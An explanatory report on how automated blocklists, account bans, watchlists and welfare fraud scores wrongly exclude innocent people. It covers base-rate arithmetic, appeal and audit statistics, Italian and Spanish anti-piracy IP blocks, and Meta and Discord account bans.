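# Wrongful exclusion and missing appeal routes in automated blocklists, account bans, watchlists and welfare fraud detection

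## What are automated exclusion systems, and how do they come to exclude innocent people?

Automated exclusion systems are lists, rules and statistical models used to deny people a service, a payment or a freedom. Mail providers use them to refuse spam, online platforms use them to close accounts, and governments use them to stop travelers and to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. All of them sometimes exclude people who have done nothing wrong, and those people often struggle to learn why or to find anyone who can reverse the decision.

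In one such error, in November 2026, Google disabled the account of a developer who posts as Noah while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, the company's AI coding app. Software that looks for signs of hijacked accounts had raised a false alarm. Millions of people saw the screenshot Noah posted, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". Noah had a viral post and a contact inside the company, but Sharma points out that most people in his position have only the appeal form.

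### Lists, rules and scores

Exclusion systems come in three forms, and the simplest is the shared list. A blocklist holds addresses, domains or accounts, and other organizations use it to refuse traffic or service. A watchlist holds the names of people treated as suspects, and airlines, banks, shops or benefit offices check people against it. The organization that turns a person away often did not compile the list and may know only that the entry exists.

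A fixed rule compares data with a condition set in advance. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) gives the example of the Dutch authorities, who in the mid-2000s looked for benefit fraud by comparing the water use at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there. Anyone can understand and check such a rule. But a mismatch can also have innocent causes, such as a faulty meter or a tenant who works away from home, and the rule doesn't distinguish these from a false address. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud seems to have worked this way. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), it searched for discrepancies between data sources, and an audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong.

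A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to have committed fraud or made an error. The model learns from past cases which characteristics went together with fraud, and the agency then investigates or cuts off people who score above some threshold. Gilman puts the Dutch childcare benefit system in this category because parts of it tried to predict what type of person was likely to cheat. Nobody wrote down the conditions for a high score, so they can't simply be looked up. A claimant can also get a high score just for resembling people the agency caught before.

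Zajko warns against overstating the role of the technology. Officials and vendors often label fairly simple automation "AI", and secretive decisions and a standing suspicion of claimants long predate machine learning. Systems can also combine models, rules and lists. A platform could score its accounts with a model, automatically close every account above a threshold, and put the phone numbers of the closed accounts on a list that stops their owners from registering again.

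### The path from a signal to an appeal

Exclusions of all kinds tend to go through the same five steps. For example, a blocklist operator might notice a small company's mail server.

1. Signal. The operator receives unwanted mail from the server's address, or a report about it.
2. Flag. The operator's software compares the signal with a threshold and adds the address to the list.
3. Spread. Mail providers that use the list pick up the new entry.
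4. Consequence. Each provider refuses the company's mail, and its invoices stop arriving.
5. Appeal. The company works out that it is on a list, finds out whose, and asks for delisting, which means removal of the entry.

Mistakes can enter at any step, but the third multiplies their effect, because hundreds of organizations then refuse mail based on one doubtful judgment without having examined the evidence. It also makes appeals harder, because the provider refuses the mail but only the list's operator can remove the entry.

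An exclusion can also spread within a single company. In the same week as Noah's ban, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that he had tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone and that Google froze his payments account. By his account, the freeze stopped his AdSense advertising income, which in turn suspended his YouTube channel from the program that pays creators. He did not claim to have lost his whole Google account, a detail that Sharma says disappeared as the post circulated. Andersen argued that Google should block only the service with the problem.

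Some people never properly start the fifth step. Foran (2026), in *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon*, reported that Amazon banned a weekly shopper in Mississauga, Ontario, from ordering over what she called a "technical glitch". When she tried to find out why, she got chatbots.

### False positives and collateral damage

A false positive is a person or sender whom the system flags for something they did not do. Noah was one, suspended after Google's software flagged a hijacking that had not happened. A software fault can produce many false positives at once. A bug in the safety systems of the chat platform Discord may have led to around 8,200 erroneous bans, according to Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*.

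Collateral damage is harm to people who were not the target but share an address, name, device or linked account with the target. Suppose a hosting company sends mail for 200 customers from one address, and one of them is a spammer. Blocklisting that address stops the spammer's mail, as intended, but also stops mail from the other 199.

Both count as wrongful exclusion, but they call for different remedies. The victim of a false positive can try to show that the accusation is untrue, but that defense isn't open to the 199 customers, because the address did send spam. They depend on the hosting company to remove the spammer or on the list operator to narrow the entry. Collateral damage also tends to be left out of accuracy figures, because an operator that checks its entries one by one would mark this listing as correct.

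### Why an accurate system can be wrong most of the time

Even with clean data and no bugs, a system that screens many people for something rare will flag a lot of innocent people. Suppose a government screens 10 million people for fraud and 1% of them, 100,000 people, are guilty. That share is the base rate. The system catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as about 98% accurate.

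The system flags 90,000 guilty people. It also flags 2% of the 9.9 million innocent people, which is 198,000. The agency therefore receives 288,000 names, and more than two-thirds of them belong to innocent people. The system's precision, the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged, is about 31%.

Now keep the system exactly as it is and change only how common fraud is.

| Base rate | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
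|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 180,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 198,000 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 199,800 | 4% |

As the base rate falls, the number of wrongly flagged people hardly changes, because nearly everybody is innocent in every row, but the number of correctly flagged people drops sharply. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 22 innocent people are flagged for each guilty one.

The general relation is short enough to state. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a system flags the guilty divided by the rate at which it flags the innocent, here 90% divided by 2%, or 45. If r is the likelihood ratio and b the base rate, then

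precision = r·b / (r·b + 1 − b).

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the formula to calculate how good a system must be. At a 1% base rate, the system must flag a guilty person 99 times as readily as an innocent one for even half its flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, the ratio must reach 891. The ratio of 45 in the example is far below both, but some real tools have even lower ratios. The paper estimates ratios of roughly 2 to 6 for the scores that American courts use before trial to predict violent re-arrest. At a base rate of 3%, a tool with a ratio of 6 would be right about 16% of the time when it flagged someone.

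Agencies often recalibrate a model so that its stated probabilities match actual outcomes. This does little to prevent wrongful exclusions, because people stay in the same order of risk and an equivalent cut-off flags the same people. A stricter cut-off can raise precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, but it also misses more guilty people. Raising precision while also catching more guilty people requires better evidence.

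A flag that is right 31% of the time is still useful. It raises the chance that a person is guilty from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 3, which is a very good reason to look at their file but nowhere near enough to justify stopping their rent money. So it matters a great deal whether a flag leads to an inquiry or directly to a penalty.

The problem has been known in computer security since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published a paper on it for intrusion detection, the software that watches networks for attacks. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that the field still had the problem two decades later. Most machine-learning detectors had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the precision in the bottom row of the table would be just under half.

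A system that flags only people who show many suspicious signs can still flag mostly innocent people. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The odds of matching 15 attributes chosen beforehand are about 3 in 10^35, but a screening system may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and about 226 innocent people in every million will match at least 15. If the million also included ten real offenders and the system caught them all, only about 4% of the people it flagged would be offenders.

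Collecting more data produces more false alerts unless the threshold also rises. If the number of attributes doubles to 2,000 and the system still flags at 15 matches, the same arithmetic gives more than 80,000 false alerts per million. The model treats the attributes as independent. Real attributes are correlated, and Pollanen finds that this makes alerts even less reliable.

The errors also fall unevenly. People whom the police or a benefits agency watch more closely collect more entries in official records, whether or not they do what the system is looking for. Pollanen shows that when a score counts such entries, a smaller share of those flagged in the more heavily watched group are guilty, even if both groups offend at the same rate. In an example with hypothetical numbers, the gap was sixfold. The result assumes that guilty people in both groups have similar records. If closer watching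 also adds entries to the records of the guilty, the gap narrows.

### Why the true error rate is seldom known

The worked example specifies who is guilty, which no operator knows. Operators do have records of appeals, and many discussions of accuracy rely on the overturn rate, the share of appealed or reviewed decisions that are reversed. That rate is a poor guide to the share of all decisions that are wrong.

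The overturn rate depends on who appeals, even if reviewers never make mistakes. Of the 288,000 flagged people in the earlier example, 69% are innocent. If 5% of the innocent and 1% of the guilty appeal, reviewers will overturn 92% of the appealed decisions. If instead 10% of the guilty appeal because they are professionals who do so routinely, and only 2% of the innocent appeal because the rest are too confused to find the form, the overturn rate drops to 31%, even though the system flagged the same people. If the agency never tells people that it has flagged them, it may receive only a handful of appeals and accurately report that it reversed almost no decisions.

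American health insurance is a different business, but its refusals raise the same problem of measurement, and it has real figures of this kind. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public program for older people, wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won 80.7% of those appeals, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). This does not show that four in five of all denials are wrong, because the success rate covers only those that were appealed. According to a 2022 report by the US health department, cited by California Insider, 13% of denied requests met the coverage rules. The two figures come from different years, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap between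 them is large.

Multiplying the two appeal figures shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all denials on appeal. If they did so because the original decisions were wrong, and not because someone sent in new documents, at least 9% of denials were errors.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three researchers at Meta, argues that appeals can establish a minimum number of wrongful removals in content moderation, but can't be used to estimate the total, because the people who appeal are unrepresentative. In the paper's invented example, a platform removes a million items, promises an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. That is more than the 30,000 errors the promise allows, so the platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. The paper does not test the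 method on an actual platform.

The number of reversed decisions gives only a minimum for the number of errors. A low count may mean few errors, few appeals, or stubborn reviewers, and a platform can lower it by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues see a related gap in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is but does not define "accuracy". A platform may therefore compute it as the share of decisions that were not overturned, in which case rejecting more complaints improves the figure.

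### What a random audit measures

The way to learn about people who never appeal is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged cases. In the worked example, an audit of 1,000 flags would find about 690 wrong, give or take 30. The result would be the same whether many innocent people appealed or none knew they had been flagged.

American states have audited unemployment insurance decisions for years. Each week they draw random samples of both paid and denied claims, which investigators independent of the original decision then audit, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Regulation requires nearly every state agency to conduct these audits, according to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*. For denied claims, the investigators reread the file, interview people again and collect new facts.

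*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 11% and 13% of denials in 2023 were improper, depending on the type of denial. A denial was improper if the worker was entitled to the money under the law and on the facts. The figures combine denials made by software and by staff, so they do not show how often automated denials are wrong.

The audits do measure how many wrongful denials ordinary procedures leave uncorrected. Before the audit, agencies had resolved 13% of the improper denials over a worker's past earnings and 2% of those over how the worker had lost the job. Some of the remaining workers may have won an appeal later, but the auditors concluded that the agencies' normal procedures could not have detected the error in about 45% of the improper denials over earnings. Results vary widely by state. In Georgia, about 35% of denials over earnings were improper, and the agency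 had resolved none of them before the audit.

Audits have weaknesses too. An auditor who uses the same mistaken rules as the system will approve the same mistakes, a danger that Agarwal and colleagues stress for platforms that grade themselves. Auditing only flagged cases also can't reveal the guilty people the system missed. Finding them requires sampling unflagged cases as well, as the American program does when it audits paid claims.

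### What fair treatment requires, and what it costs

Due process is the legal term for the minimum that a person should get from whoever decides against them. Somebody tells you about the decision (notice) and what it rests on (reasons). You get a chance to answer before a person or body with no stake in the result (a hearing). If you are right, they correct the decision (a remedy), and they do it soon enough to help you. These parts depend on one another. The Amazon customer could hardly answer a charge that nobody had explained to her. A worker who wins back unemployment benefit after losing her apartment has had a hearing and a remedy, but both came too late.

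Gilman considers hearings vital for benefit claimants but insufficient. Hearings deal with one case at a time, while the software produces thousands, and they achieve little if nobody there can explain how the system reached its result.

Operators tolerate errors for reasons that are sometimes good. Thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, 11% to 15% of what the program paid out. According to Gilman, criminal groups did much of this, using stolen identities and bots that filed claims in several states at once. In the 2024 reporting period, the U.S. Department of Labor still estimated that 14.41% of unemployment payments were improper, a figure that includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. A mail provider without filters would flood its users with spam, and a platform that never locked suspicious accounts would leave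 hijacked accounts under the hijackers' control. Google compares its own checks to a bank's monitoring for fraudulent access.

Automated exclusion systems rely partly on speed and secrecy to stop abuse. A thief who is warned a week ahead has a week to empty the account, and a spammer who is given the full reasons learns which signal to avoid next time. That argument is strongest against giving detailed reasons in advance, and much weaker against telling people afterwards that they are on a list or letting them prove who they are. After Noah's case, Google said it would greatly expand verification by text message so that more users could lift a mistaken suspension themselves. This kind of check reveals nothing about how the detection works, but it would do little for benefit claimants, whose identity is rarely in dispute.

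The two kinds of mistake also affect operators very differently. Missed fraud shows up in an agency's own accounts, and programs are supposed to keep improper payments below 10% under federal law. When the agency wrongly refuses a claim, the worker goes without the money and still has to pay rent.

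## How do email and network blocklists hit innocent senders, and how do those senders get off?

Shared blocklists began with email. In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam. Other network managers wanted to use it, and competing lists followed, as Levine recounts in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010). Mail servers now check such lists constantly. Firewalls use similar lists to block dangerous websites, and internet providers in Italy and Spain use them to block pirate football streams.

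### How a mail server checks a list

Every machine on the internet has a numerical address. Blocklist operators publish their entries through the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers normally use to look up a website's address by its name. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message.

1. The receiving mail server reverses the four numbers to 99.2.0.192 and puts the list's own domain name after them.
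2. It looks up the resulting name in the DNS, as if it wanted to visit a website.
3. If the address is on the list, the lookup returns a code, usually 127.0.0.2. If not, it returns an error meaning that no such name exists.
4. After a match, the server typically refuses the message, and the sender gets a bounce message that may name the list.

The code can also indicate why an address is listed. Spamhaus, the most widely used blocklist operator, uses different codes for spam sources and malware-infected machines. But according to Levine, mail servers mostly ignore the difference and treat any code as a match. This matters because some lists include addresses that nobody has accused of anything, such as those that internet providers assign to home users. A more careful server would count a match as one signal among several in a spam score.

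In *HADES Attack*, a study presented in 2025, Li, Lu and colleagues measured how many mail servers rely on blocklists. They searched for blocklist names in 190 million bounce messages that the Chinese email provider Coremail had received over 15 months. Mail servers for 307,244 domains had cited a blocklist. More than 90% of those domains used Spamhaus, and about 95% relied on a single list. The true number is higher, since many bounce messages don't name the list. The researchers also put a test server on Spamhaus's list and sent mail from it to 15 popular email services, seven of which rejected more than 99% of it. A mistaken Spamhaus listing can therefore cut a sender off from a large part of the email system.

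### How innocent senders get listed

Blocklist operators find spammers mainly with spam traps, which are email addresses that belong to nobody. They hide these addresses where spammers harvest them, such as in the source code of web pages, and treat anyone who writes to them as a spammer. Operators also use complaints from recipients, the mail traffic of customers whose spam they filter, and data from partners. Their rules for deciding what to list are mostly secret.

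A message to a trap is weaker evidence of spamming than it looks. Some traps are old addresses that once belonged to real people, so a shop can hit one by writing to a customer who closed that email account years ago. Others use misspellings of popular domains such as Hotmail, so a sender can hit one by mistyping an address. Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus traps in those 15 months, and Li and colleagues observed that ordinary users often do so by accident. They also showed that outsiders can deliberately get innocent servers onto the lists of 14 of the 29 operators they studied.

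Sharing a server with a spammer can get innocent senders blocked even when the evidence of spam is good. Big mail services send messages for millions of customers through the same servers. Li and colleagues monitored 50,987 outgoing servers of popular mail services and websites for two months. About 77% appeared on at least one blocklist, and 17% on Spamhaus's. The listed servers included some from Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo. Some of the listed servers had no doubt sent spam for somebody, but their other users had done nothing wrong.

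Home and mobile connections have a similar problem, because providers put several customers behind one address or pass an address from one customer to the next. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) examined 151 public blocklists and found such reused addresses on 53% to 60% of them. A listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users or last up to 44 days. In a survey of 65 network operators, which the same team reported in APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), 76% blamed changing addresses for errors in the lists, yet 59% used lists to block traffic outright.

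Blocking most listed addresses probably causes little collateral damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) matched several blocklists against data on which websites share an address. Almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. The study concluded that good lists cause only minimal collateral damage. But the harm from a list depends heavily on its few worst entries, as the football blocks described below show.

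### Listing whole ranges on purpose

Some operators knowingly list innocent senders. Uceprotect, for example, publishes one list of single addresses, another of blocks of neighboring addresses, and a third of entire networks.

The argument for this is that spammers change addresses quickly and cheaply, so a list of single addresses is always out of date. A hosting company that earns money from spammers may ignore complaints from strangers, but will find it harder to ignore paying customers whose mail stops arriving. The argument against is that it uses those customers as leverage. They didn't choose to share a host with the spammer and can't remove him. Moving to another host takes a small business time and money, whereas spammers move all the time. The pressure also achieves nothing if the host gives the spammer a new address somewhere else.

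A range listing does more harm when abusers are scattered than when they are packed closely together. *90th Minute*, a 2025 study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues of Italy's blocking of pirate football streams, counted blocked addresses by hosting company. At one company, GZ Remittance, 1,035 blocked addresses fell within 15 ranges of 256. Listing all 15 ranges would have covered 3,840 addresses, more than a quarter of them already blocked. At OVH, a large French host, 719 blocked addresses were scattered over 494 such ranges. Listing those would have covered about 126,000 addresses, of which 0.6% were already blocked. If spam is distributed in a similar way, a range listing might be justified at GZ Remittance but would be indefensible at OVH.

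### Dead lists that match everything

A blocklist can become dangerous when its operator stops running it. Mail servers keep querying it for years because nobody remembers to change their settings. Some operators have stopped the queries by making the list return a match for every address on the internet, so any server still using it refuses all incoming mail. In another case Levine describes, an operator abandoned its domain and the new owner pointed every name under it to a website, which had much the same effect. One defunct list, according to its entry in *RBL Details to will-spam-for-food.eu.org*, carried a notice asking administrators to remove it from their configuration "or bad things" would happen.

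Mail servers can guard against faulty lists by checking two test addresses from time to time. Every proper list must return a match for 127.0.0.2 and no match for 127.0.0.1, so a server can drop any list that fails. Li and colleagues ran these tests, or the equivalent for domain names, on 946 lists named on public websites, and only 126 passed.

### False alarms about websites

Security companies use software that combines hand-written rules with machine learning to judge whether a website's domain name is malicious. The software considers factors such as the wording of the name, when it was registered and what the site's pages contain. *Indicator of Benignity*, a 2026 study by Liu, Sun and colleagues, analyzed six years of complaints to one large vendor. The vendor flags 1.6 million new domains a day, and more than 65,000 organizations use its verdicts in their firewalls.

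Between 2019 and 2024 users reported 123,491 false positives, and the vendor's staff accepted 98% of the reports. We can infer little from this about the share of all flags that are wrong, since users report only the errors they notice. Many of the accepted reports concerned small business websites that were dangerous when flagged, because attackers had broken into them, but stayed flagged after the owners cleaned them up.

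Corrections came late, with half of the reports arriving more than 120 days after the vendor had flagged the domain. The vendor already exempts many popular websites from blocking, and the study found that exempting more of them would do little. All the public popularity rankings combined covered only about 38% of the reported domains, since such rankings favor well-known companies and miss small businesses with simple websites.

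Liu and colleagues therefore built a tool that looks for evidence that a flagged domain is innocent. A large language model searches the web for pages that tie the domain to a real organization. It then checks whether someone trustworthy vouches for those pages, and continues until it reaches a government website or runs out of results. In a test on past complaints, the tool cleared about 68% of the domains it should have. Of the domains it cleared, 99.2% deserved clearing, only slightly more than the 99.0% it would have scored by clearing every domain.

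In a more informative two-month field trial in 2025, the tool examined newly flagged domains but could not change any verdict. It found apparently trustworthy evidence for 6,571 of them. Staff had to check each one, and they confirmed 4,338, about two-thirds, as false positives. A leading popularity ranking would have caught six of these. Another 2,051 were legitimate websites that attackers had hacked. In the other 182 cases the evidence was wrong, mostly because the language model had made it up.

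The tool can help only owners who have left a public record. It checked more than a million domains, and for 98.5% of them the search engine returned nothing useful. It also ignores social media, where attackers can easily plant false evidence, although a small business may have no other public presence. Still, the vendor corrected more than 4,000 mistakes without waiting for complaints.

### Football blocks in Italy and Spain

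Two countries now block pirate streams of live matches very quickly, because a block that arrives after the match ends is useless. Spain's top football league, LaLiga, says piracy costs its clubs €600 million to €700 million a year. Blocking an IP address may be the only practical option when the host ignores complaints or the stream has no domain name.

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, started in February 2024. Copyright holders enter addresses and domain names on a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, without anyone checking the request first. In the first month, blocking one address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, a copyright holder submitted a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both failed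 for several hours.

Sommese and colleagues reconstructed the secret blocklist from a leaked copy, which they checked against AGCOM's lookup website and a similar one run by an Italian internet provider. By June 2025 it contained 10,918 addresses, of which the system had released only 152. They then looked for websites on the blocked addresses, inspected those that still responded, and found 510 with no connection to streaming, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. All but two were blocked by address rather than by domain name. The count is a minimum, because the researchers left out 804 sites they could not classify. On average, affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days.

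Italy created an appeal process in October 2024. An owner can ask AGCOM to lift a block after showing that nothing illegal is going on, but only within five days, according to later conference slides by Sommese. AGCOM does not publish the list. Since 2025 owners have been able to look up a single address on its website, but they must first suspect that Piracy Shield is the problem. A Portuguese hosting company noticed only that its email to Italian customers had stopped working. It asked its supplier for a new address and learned the reason when the researchers called.

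In Spain, a Barcelona commercial court ordered internet providers in December 2024 to block addresses linked to pirate streams during football matches. The ruling lists 123 addresses and lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their own discretion, according to coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*. LaLiga's president has put the number of blocked addresses at around 3,000 each weekend.

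The best measurement of the damage is *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, published in 2026 by OONI, a nonprofit that monitors internet censorship. OONI compared connection attempts by volunteers in Spain with the same attempts from Germany, and worked out which domains used the blocked addresses. Between January and June 2026, the blocks affected 554,507 of the 9.2 million domains it examined, about 6%. That total includes the pirate sites themselves, as well as Amnesty International's Irish site and the Australian Senate's. During most matches, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. Cloudflare accounted for 90% of the affected domains, and a single address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for more than 18,000.

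These numbers are consistent with the finding that most listed addresses host few websites. Amazon owned most of the blocked addresses in Spain, but those addresses accounted for only about 2% of the affected domains. An operator could prevent nearly all the damage by exempting a small number of heavily shared addresses. A 2023 paper from the European Union's intellectual property office recommended excluding shared hosting from blocking, but this would also give pirates an obvious way to avoid being blocked.

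One Saturday night, the blocks even took down the customer support forum of Movistar, the internet provider whose sister company had helped obtain the court order, as Van der Sar reported in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*. Movistar's forum moved to another delivery network the next day. Smaller businesses have fared worse. The blocks resumed with the new season, according to Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, and by late October a consultant near Alicante had lost access to his own company for 115 hours. The headline of Bustos (2026), *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, includes the quotation "Everyone knows what is happening and nobody fixes it."

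### Four ways off a list

Most of the 29 email blocklist operators in the study by Li and colleagues remove entries automatically when the abuse stops. In tests with the researchers' own servers, Spamhaus removed the address after a week, and most of the others took between one week and 30 days. Unlike an appeal, automatic expiry also helps senders who never find out that they are on a list. But an entry may expire only after the website is gone, because some domain registries, the organizations that manage endings such as .xyz, use blocklists to take new domains offline. Li and colleagues found four registries that did so for more than half of the listed domains under some of their endings.

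Many operators also remove an address early if the sender asks, proves control of it and explains what went wrong. They can be generous because they can quickly relist a spammer who lied, and many stop offering early removal to repeat offenders. Removal is harder to get for customers of a shared server. One operator, S5h, accepts requests only from the listed address itself, which shuts out anyone who rents space on someone else's machine.

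Senders also struggle to explain an incident they know nothing about. Two operators give listed senders copies of the offending mail, which is about the clearest explanation a sender could get. Li and colleagues advise against this because the copies can reveal spam traps. They suggest that operators publish how long and how often an address has been listed, which would give the sender some information without exposing a trap.

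Manual review suits cases that need judgment, such as a hacked website that may still be infected. The security vendor's 98% acceptance rate suggests that its reviewers were willing to admit mistakes. But its complaint form didn't let reviewers ask follow-up questions, and the people who complained, mostly security staff at the vendor's customers, often argued the wrong point. Some wrote that the flagged site was empty or only redirected to Google, but attackers also disguise malicious sites that way. They might have done better if the vendor had told them it suspected a break-in.

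Three operators charge for early removal, in some cases up to $500. A fee pays for staff time and may discourage spammers from asking repeatedly, but it doesn't establish whether the listing was correct, and it gives the operator a financial reason to list more addresses. At Uceprotect and Spfbl, two of the three, the researchers' test entries expired after seven days, so paying only shortens the wait. Avoiding a week's wait may well be worth $500 to a business that sends its invoices by email, even if it did nothing wrong.

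### Why courts have rarely helped

The best-known lawsuit over a blocklist ended with an award of $3. In 2006 e360, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued the British organization Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus withdrew its defense, arguing that the American court had no jurisdiction over it, and the judge awarded e360 about $11.7 million by default. In 2007 a federal appeals court let the default stand but threw out the sum because nobody had properly examined the evidence for it. The trial court then awarded $27,002 in 2010, which the appeals court cut to $3 in 2011 because e360 had failed to prove how much the listing had cost it.

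Listed senders also struggle to hold either the blocklist operator or the mail provider responsible. Li and colleagues note that some blocklist operators believe they only supply information and that the mail provider decides whether to refuse mail. Mail providers have strong legal protection in the United States. In 2008 a judge dismissed e360's suit against the internet provider Comcast under a federal law that shields companies when they act in good faith to block material they consider objectionable.

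In Spain a court ordered the blocking, but the affected website owners have still found no remedy. RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, asked the Constitutional Court to examine the blocks and the damage they cause. The court declined because the case lacked "special constitutional significance", according to Van der Sar's *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. It also refused to hear an appeal by Cloudflare, and it did not rule in either case on whether the blocks are lawful, as ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reported in early December. Cloudflare had already complained to the American government that "no judicial opportunity for remedy" existed in Spain, according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the matter, but the court's decision supports its complaint.

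### What could work for people

Automatic expiry has the best evidence of the four methods, from both the timings by Li and colleagues and the contrast between the two football systems. Spanish providers mostly lifted their blocks shortly after each match, while in Italy, where blocks had no end date, innocent websites stayed unreachable for most of a year. Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts but doesn't prevent it, and the Spanish blocks return every weekend.

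Expiry works well for internet addresses partly because the evidence goes stale. A different customer may have the address next month, and the operator can relist it within hours if the spam starts again. A person suspected of fraud or terrorism is still the same person a week later, and an agency that believes the suspicion is unlikely to drop it because seven days have passed without incident. Self-service removal is also hard to apply to people. A sender can prove control of a mail server with a few clicks, and the operator risks only another burst of spam if it is wrong, but benefit claimants are rarely flagged over who they are, so proving their identity wouldn't clear them. People also can't get a new identity from a supplier, so the Portuguese hosting company's way out isn't open to them.

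Bounce messages would be easier to copy. They reach the sender within minutes, and the best ones name the blocklist and link to a page about the entry without revealing any spam traps.

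## Why are accounts wrongly banned, and why do platforms' own appeals miss it?

Most entries on an email blocklist lapse within a few weeks, but a ban from a large platform usually has no end date, and the company that imposed it also decides the appeal. Besides the ability to send messages, someone banned from Facebook or Google can lose twenty years of photos, a small firm's customer contacts and the login for dozens of other services.

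### Meta's two tracks to a ban

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, closes accounts in two ways. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes them most clearly. It is the first decision on an account ban by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation.

Meta disables some accounts for repeated violations. When it removes a post, it tells the user which policy the post broke and may put a strike on the account. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Later strikes bring restrictions, and Meta disables the account when the count reaches a threshold. Severe strikes have a separate threshold, and all strikes expire after a year.

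On the other track, which the Board calls "one and done", a single violation is enough if Meta considers it egregious. Posting child sexual exploitation material, making genuine threats of violence and dealing in high-risk drugs can all qualify. Meta told the Board that it judges these cases individually, on factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".

Wrongful bans are far more likely when a platform bans an account after one flag than when it requires several. Suppose software wrongly flags one innocent post in 10,000 and someone posts 500 times a year. If one flag is enough for a ban, that person has about a 5% chance of losing the account within the year. If it takes five flags, the chance is about one in 400 million. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, because a swimwear shop that is wrongly flagged for one photo will probably be flagged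 again for the next. Even so, under a five-flag rule the shop would get some warnings and a chance to object before it lost the account.

Instagram users get less of this protection than Facebook users. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from livestreaming, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. A shop with 800 followers could therefore go from a few warnings straight to a permanent ban. Users who read the rules may still not know how many strikes can lead to a 30-day restriction on posting, because one of Meta's public pages says five and another says ten.

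### Software that finds abuse in harmless pictures

In July 2026 Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned around 8,200 accounts since May, and about 200 more over a single weekend. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags similar images as well as exact copies. The 200 had posted pictures with grids, such as chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. The rest had posted other harmless images. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reported that one user said Discord had permanently suspended him over alleged child sexual abuse material when he had posted a Minecraft screenshot.

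Discord knew that its matching made such mistakes, so its staff are supposed to review every match while the system only pauses the user's uploads. A bug turned the pause into a ban and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the account, according to the company's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). The reviewers apparently made the right decision thousands of times, but the accounts stayed banned. Discord must have had records of which accounts its staff had cleared and which were still banned, and routinely comparing them would probably have exposed the fault in May.

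The company says it has unbanned everyone the bug affected. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that X users attached a note to the company's announcement disputing this claim.

The causes of Meta's mistakes are harder to establish because the company seldom explains them. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster in 2025 to complain of wrongful bans, many of them over child sexual exploitation. Meta told none of the people in the article which post had broken the rules. "Lucia", a 21-year-old in Texas, could only guess that a photo of herself and a friend in bikini tops had led the software to classify them as minors. Felicia Chalikias, who runs a spray tanning business in Canada, told CTV News that no child had ever appeared on her accounts. She said she had lost half her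 clients because of the ban.

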